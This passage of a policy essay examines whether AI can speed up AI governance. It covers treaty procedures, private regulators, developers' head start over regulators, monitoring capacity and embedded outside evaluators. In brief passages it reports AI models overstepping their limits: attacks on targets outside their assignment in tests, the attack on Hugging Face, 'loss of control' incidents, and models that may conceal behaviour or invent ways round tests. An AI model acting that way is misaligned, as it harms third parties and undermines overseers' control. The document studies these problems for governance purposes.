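| Design | Time for each change | Authority handed over | What then sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | 16 months after adoption | A state that does not object has agreed | The vote to adopt, then a fixed wait |
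| Binding adjustment | About 8 months after adoption | A meeting of members can bind all of them | Scientific advice and the members' agreement |
| Agreed trigger | Days or weeks after the finding | Experts' findings bring duties into effect | Evaluation, which AI can partly speed up |
| One-month convention | One month, plus ratification | Delegates draft; states still decide | Ratification |
| Licensed private regulators | Weeks or months | Private firms write the detailed rules | Technical work, where AI helps most |

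The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance, which means that a treaty amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Amendments to its main safety treaty used to need explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the members, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough. A new version of the treaty introduced tacit acceptance in 1974.

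The method works only if members first adopt the amendment. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft framework that combines fuel standards with a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Before the vote to adopt it that October, American ministers threatened to impose sanctions, tariffs and port fees on countries that backed it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. Members put off the decision for a year.

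Five more days of talks in November 2026 did not settle the dispute. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the rules would enter into force 16 months after adoption, so they cannot apply before 2028. Members then approved a weaker text without adopting it, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Tacit acceptance saves years on amendments that most members regard as technical, but a powerful member that sees an amendment as a tax can still block it before the acceptance period begins.

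The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list. The change binds all members six months after the official notice, with no right to opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. In June 1990, members adopted both kinds of change at a meeting in London. The tighter schedules took effect in March 1991, about 8 months after the meeting, and the amendment took effect in August 1992, about 25 months after it.

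The choice of procedure also determines how much AI can help. Suppose preparing either change takes 12 months (an invented figure) and AI makes this work four times as fast.

| Procedure | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | 12 + 25 = 37 months | 3 + 25 = 28 months | 1.3 |
| Binding adjustment | 12 + 8 = 20 months | 3 + 8 = 11 months | 1.8 |

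Without AI, changing the procedure saves 17 months, more than AI saves under either procedure. The two together cut the time from 37 months to 11, a factor of 3.4. An AI treaty could use the same method for compute thresholds, as the EU already does within its own law. States would have to agree to be bound by decisions made at later meetings, and they are more likely to accept this for a number on a list than for a new kind of duty.

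### Triggers and a convention agreed beforehand

By agreeing on a trigger in advance, states make the political decision before anyone knows exactly whom it will affect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states agree to block training runs above a set amount of computing. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, and could lower it if a model reached a known level of ability with less computing than earlier models had needed. AI could test models' abilities and prepare the revisions, so the speed of revision would depend largely on the speed of evaluation. However, the paper does not assume that the political will for such a system exists.

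States would also have to agree on when a trigger's conditions had been met. If they had set the trigger at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could have fallen above or below it, depending on how evaluators scored its cheating. Governments may also refuse to act on a clear result. The EU's budget rules limited deficits to 3% of GDP and included a procedure that could end in fines for countries that broke the limit. In November 2003, after France and Germany had broken it, EU finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them.

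Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, collects several broader proposals for a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than now:

- No company or country should start an "intelligence explosion" (AI progress that feeds on itself and rapidly accelerates) unless someone else already has or most other nations agree.
- Economic and technological growth should never exceed a fixed rate, perhaps five times that of 2023.
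- Countries should promise early not to use powerful AI to violate one another's sovereignty, even if nobody can enforce the promise.
- At an agreed level of AI capability, the world should call a constitutional convention to decide how to proceed.

Finnveden notes that the first, second and fourth of these would work much better if countries could verify that everyone was slowing down. For the convention, he suggests a first round lasting a year and 1,000 people drawn from nations in proportion to population. About 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States, which would make it hard to win the consent of the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

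A later version of the idea gives the United States most of the control and allows much less time. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks and economic indicators, would declare that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States, having committed in advance, would then pause the most advanced AI development for one month and host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would have better AI assistance than any negotiators have today. Policy researchers would know to prepare for it, so they could do much of the drafting before it opened.

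The leading country may not want to pause, and it could lose its lead if that lead is shorter than a month. Supporters of the plan reply that a pause would lower the risk that rivals steal the technology or attack, and that political leaders will worry that an intelligence explosion could remove them from power. The panel could also declare an explosion that never comes. If progress were extremely fast, the explosion might be well advanced before the delegates met.

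Ratification is a larger problem for the timetable. The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 wrote its text in four months, and enough states took another nine to ratify it. If AI helped delegates finish in one month but ratification still took nine, development would resume eight or nine months before the treaties bound anyone. At a doubling time of four months, AI time horizons would double about twice in that interval, and more often if an intelligence explosion had begun.

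States could close this gap by applying the treaties provisionally. Governments did so with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which took effect provisionally in 1948 and governed much of world trade on that basis until 1995. AI assistance with drafting could then determine how soon rules took effect. Provisional application would also let executives commit their countries before legislatures had voted, which some constitutions restrict.

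### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments hand more of the work of regulating AI to private firms. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

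California's SB 813, as drafted in spring 2025, would have created a voluntary system for private bodies to certify AI models. The state's attorney general could have designated these bodies for renewable three-year terms. A developer with a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property.

Once a licensing law is in force, a private regulator could change its tests within weeks of a new model's release. Most of the remaining work is evaluation and analysis, and the regulator can buy new AI tools without waiting for a public budget. AI assistance could largely determine how fast the rules change.

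Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling, and many of the highest ratings proved badly wrong. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, but oversight works best when harms are frequent enough to measure. If a catastrophe happens only once in decades, a lax regulator's record looks the same as a strict one's until then, so officials would have to inspect regulators' methods as well as their results.

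## The developers' head start in using their own systems

The symmetry argument's third premise is that those who govern can use comparable AI systems at about the same time as developers. AI companies use their new models first, often to build the next ones, and even a well-funded private regulator cannot buy a model that the developer still keeps to itself. The premise is therefore false if "the same time" means the same day. How much the head start matters depends on its length and on which regulatory tasks need the newest model.

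### The parts of the head start

| Part | What happens | Who controls its length |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff use the model before anyone outside can | The developer |
| Restricted release | Selected organisations get the model, or the public gets a version that refuses some requests | The developer |
| Procurement and security approval | A government buys access and checks that the service can handle confidential data | The government |
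| Learning to use it | Officials change how they work, organise their data and settle who answers for mistakes | The government |

If the parts add up to h months and AI time horizons double every D months, the developer's newest model has a horizon R times as long as that of the regulator's model:

R = 2^(h/D)

For example, three months of internal use and six months of procurement make a nine-month delay. With a doubling time of four months, that delay spans 2.25 doublings, a factor of about 4.8. The factor stays the same if neither h nor D changes. But if AI development doubles its pace, D falls to two months and the same delay spans 4.5 doublings, a factor of about 23.

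R compares time horizons and does not measure how useful the models are. Many of an official's tasks are short enough for either model, so an official whose model has a fifth of the time horizon of the developer's model does not work five times as slowly.

Learning to use a system may take longer than buying it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on research into digital government to argue that agencies benefit from AI only if they also change their routines, data and lines of accountability. Xavier does not estimate how long these changes take. In a study by He and colleagues, engineers at a software firm took ten months to double their output. A ministry with strict confidentiality rules could take longer. But much of what officials learn on one model carries over to the next, so learning should delay the first useful system more than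 later ones.

### Documented intervals in 2026

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Its researchers were using the model heavily before the company announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. The company's estimate of a fourfold gain in output comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, described by gentic.news.

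OpenAI has published no comparable starting date for GPT-6 Astra. By 7 August 2026 it was restricting internal work on the model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of capability. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so access for that work remained restricted after the public release.

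The longest head start is in METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company's recent acceleration came from unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased more than three months later, when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is one of the three.

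| Model | Interval | Length | Growth in time horizons at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use to restricted release | 42 days | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Known internal work to restricted release | At least 27 days | At least 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training to METR's report, still unreleased | 97 to 127 days | 1.7 to 2.1 times |

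If procurement took six months after the six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, the head start would be about 7.4 months, a factor of 3.6. If the government instead met the Pentagon's 30-day limit for deploying new models, the head start would be about 2.4 months, a factor of 1.5. In this example, the government controls the larger part of the delay. But Model 2 suggests that the period of internal use may be getting longer, and faster procurement cannot shorten it.

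Withholding a model for safety can lengthen the developer's head start, but only if the developer keeps using the model internally. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Around the same time, it announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A developer gains little from a withheld model during such a pause. If OpenAI's staff resumed using the model while its public release stayed on hold, the company's head start would grow.

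The head start also delays noticing, the first stage of the governance cycle. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policy makers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone who saw only public models could have argued that there was a single jump with Mythos and that the pace barely changed afterward.

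Outside checks can arrive late for the same reason. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, almost four months, or nearly one doubling, after that date. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

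### Scale

A regulator that gets a model on the same day as the developer may still run far fewer copies of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's new R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. None of the work measured reached AL5.

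Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them, which is an obvious weakness. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If 26% of the work took 26% of the working time, and AI cut that time to zero without speeding up anything else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up factor of only 1.35. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which may explain why estimates of the overall effect are higher.

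Government institutes are small compared with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Congress allowed the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million in 2024. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote the use of AI in Europe instead of enforcing the AI Act. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice the UK institute's budget.

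Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a second automated review, which passes about 50 to people. Reading all the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take outside inspectors 1,667 hours a week, the full-time work of about 42 people. Inspecting this one company would occupy a large part of the UK institute's technical staff.

METR's investigation of Anthropic was smaller still, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week that is 1,100 hours, which 30,000 agents together work in just over two minutes. An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of an expert's, and METR also used AI to analyse data. Regulators also do not need to match a developer's effort, because checking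 a claim usually takes less work than building a model, and inspectors can check a sample. But if developers run ten times as many agents next year and an institute's budget stays flat, its samples will cover a smaller share of the work.

### How regulators can narrow the gap

Some institutes get access to models before the public does. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so for these tests it had a less restricted model than paying customers got later. In a full simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs.

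An institute may be allowed to test what a new model can do to a computer network but not to use the model for its own work, so its analysts may still write their reports with an older one. Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version shortly before release, whereas some of the worst failures may happen inside the company much earlier. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose at this earlier stage.

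Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give people another way around the developers' restrictions. They trail the best closed models by about four months, though the gap varies over time. Stanford HAI (2026) found that, in a ranking based on which models' answers people prefer, the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

A government with its own approved servers could install an open-weight model soon after its release. But the four-month lag of open-weight models is measured against closed models that the public can already use. If the developer had used its closed model internally for three months before releasing it, the regulator would be seven months behind the developer. That is 1.75 doublings, or a factor of 3.4, which is better than the 4.8 in the first illustration but worse than buying a closed model within 30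 days. Several of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, and Western governments may not accept those models for sensitive work.

Regulators may not need the best model for many tasks. Software that sorts public comments or finds a cask in camera footage can be useful even if its model is a year old. In the AuditBench experiments, even a fairly small model found some of the hidden behaviours. The head start matters most when regulators must catch a newer model that conceals something or invents a way round a test, because an older model may do that job worse as well as more slowly.

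### Differential acceleration

Governments and funders can also prepare particular uses of AI so that they arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the case for this kind of differential acceleration. The tools they favour include forecasting systems, automated safety research and software that verifies treaties. An AI arms inspector, for example, might examine a site without revealing its secrets. They describe four ways to bring such tools forward:

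- collect good data and build tests of performance, since developers improve models fastest at tasks they can score;
- build the application around current models, so that a better model can go straight into it;
- persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for these uses;
- prepare institutions to adopt the tools through better interfaces, privacy protection and a trusted brand.

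The first of these fits the evidence from alignment research, where Anthropic's automated researchers made fast progress on failures that already had benchmarks. Anthropic has also published a starting point for the third. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

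Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that products with an obvious market could be sped up only a little, perhaps by weeks or a few months, but that neglected tools could arrive many months or even years earlier. Software for nuclear inspectors has few buyers, which may be why the European Commission's own scientists built the inspectors' software. Even a small gain can matter when AI moves fast, because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it protects against. If preparation cut procurement in the first illustration from six months to one, the head start would fall from nine months to four and the factor from 4.8 to 2.

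One objection is that building these tools could speed up AI in general and bring its dangers closer. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that the net effect is probably very small for a tool such as one for negotiation, which is far from core AI research. It could attract investment to AI, but it could also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. This argument is weaker for automated research, because methods for automating one field may help automate another. Forethought accepts this as a real harm to weigh against the benefit of having the tool sooner. The reply is convincing for software that reads treaty declarations, but less so for automated alignment research, which uses many of the same skills as capabilities research.

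Critics could also say that the effort will have little lasting effect, because companies might have built the same product anyway or a new model might make it obsolete. The authors answer that even a brief lead can help if it comes at a critical time, and that general datasets outlast software written for one model. A harder problem is that people can misuse the tools. The authors acknowledge that software that helps groups coordinate could help a small clique take power and keep it. A tool for monitoring treaties could also help a government watch its own citizens.

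In March 2025 they wrote that they preferred speeding up protective tools to slowing down dangerous ones, because anyone can build a tool without permission, while a slowdown needs wide agreement and creates opponents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. That weakens the claim that slowing down must be adversarial, though President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the idea. The two policies are also compatible. None of the estimates of how much sooner a tool could be ready is based on a measured example, so regulators would do best to start with cheap preparations, such as approving servers and collecting test cases, which help whichever model they later buy.

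### Regulators that depend on the firms they regulate

Faster adoption can make evaluators depend on the companies they investigate if those companies supply the best tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic supplied the tokens (units of model use) that METR used to analyse much of the data in its study of the company. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but an evaluator who needed such help would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

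Government agencies can also lose access to a developer's models. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on some military uses. An agency that had built its inspections around Claude would have had to rebuild them with a model from another company, and it might have to inspect that company too.

A regulator's questions can reveal its plans too. If officials ask a company's model to look for weaknesses in the company's safety report, anyone who can read the logs learns what they are looking for. Contracts can forbid the company to read the logs, but the regulator then has to verify that it complies. The model might also rate its maker's work too favorably, as an AI grader might when grading a related model.

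Using models from two or more rival developers reduces most of these risks, as it does in evaluation. For the most sensitive investigations, a regulator could run an open-weight model on its own servers and accept the longer lag. It could choose differently for tasks that give a model's maker little to exploit, such as summarising public comments on farm subsidies.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could observe a model while the company was still training it or using it internally, and warn of problems months before its public release. This would shorten the delay in noticing problems even if regulators' tools had not improved.

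The companies moved from pledges to contracts within about two months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Company | Team or duration | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Began by 15 October | Risks of models and safety practices |
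| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Terms still open in September | Safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors |
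| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models during training |

These arrangements give assessors less access than employees have. At OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with staff the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

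Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He quotes Apollo's publishing terms, which let OpenAI remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but do not let it remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential.

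Control over publication was in dispute from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after they promised independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of the full text.

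METR's November study of Anthropic shows the drawback of such control, because the company redacted much of the key evidence. The study began before the September pledge, and McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded programme, but it gave outsiders unusually deep access. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government institute with cleared staff and secure computers.

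Independence is also a problem at Anthropic. The company pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

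Outside review has already changed what the public knows. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey with questions that were too coarse, and its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR's own study gave the public an independent estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

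Embedding evaluators in a company narrows the information gap more than the capability gap. Access like an employee's could include using the newest internal model for their own analysis, in which case the developers would have no head start over them. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), however, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models during the November study. Evaluators also cannot order a company to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about development.

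Governments can force companies to disclose information they would otherwise withhold. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, but a case can last for years, and the documents would mostly show how the company had used models it had since replaced.
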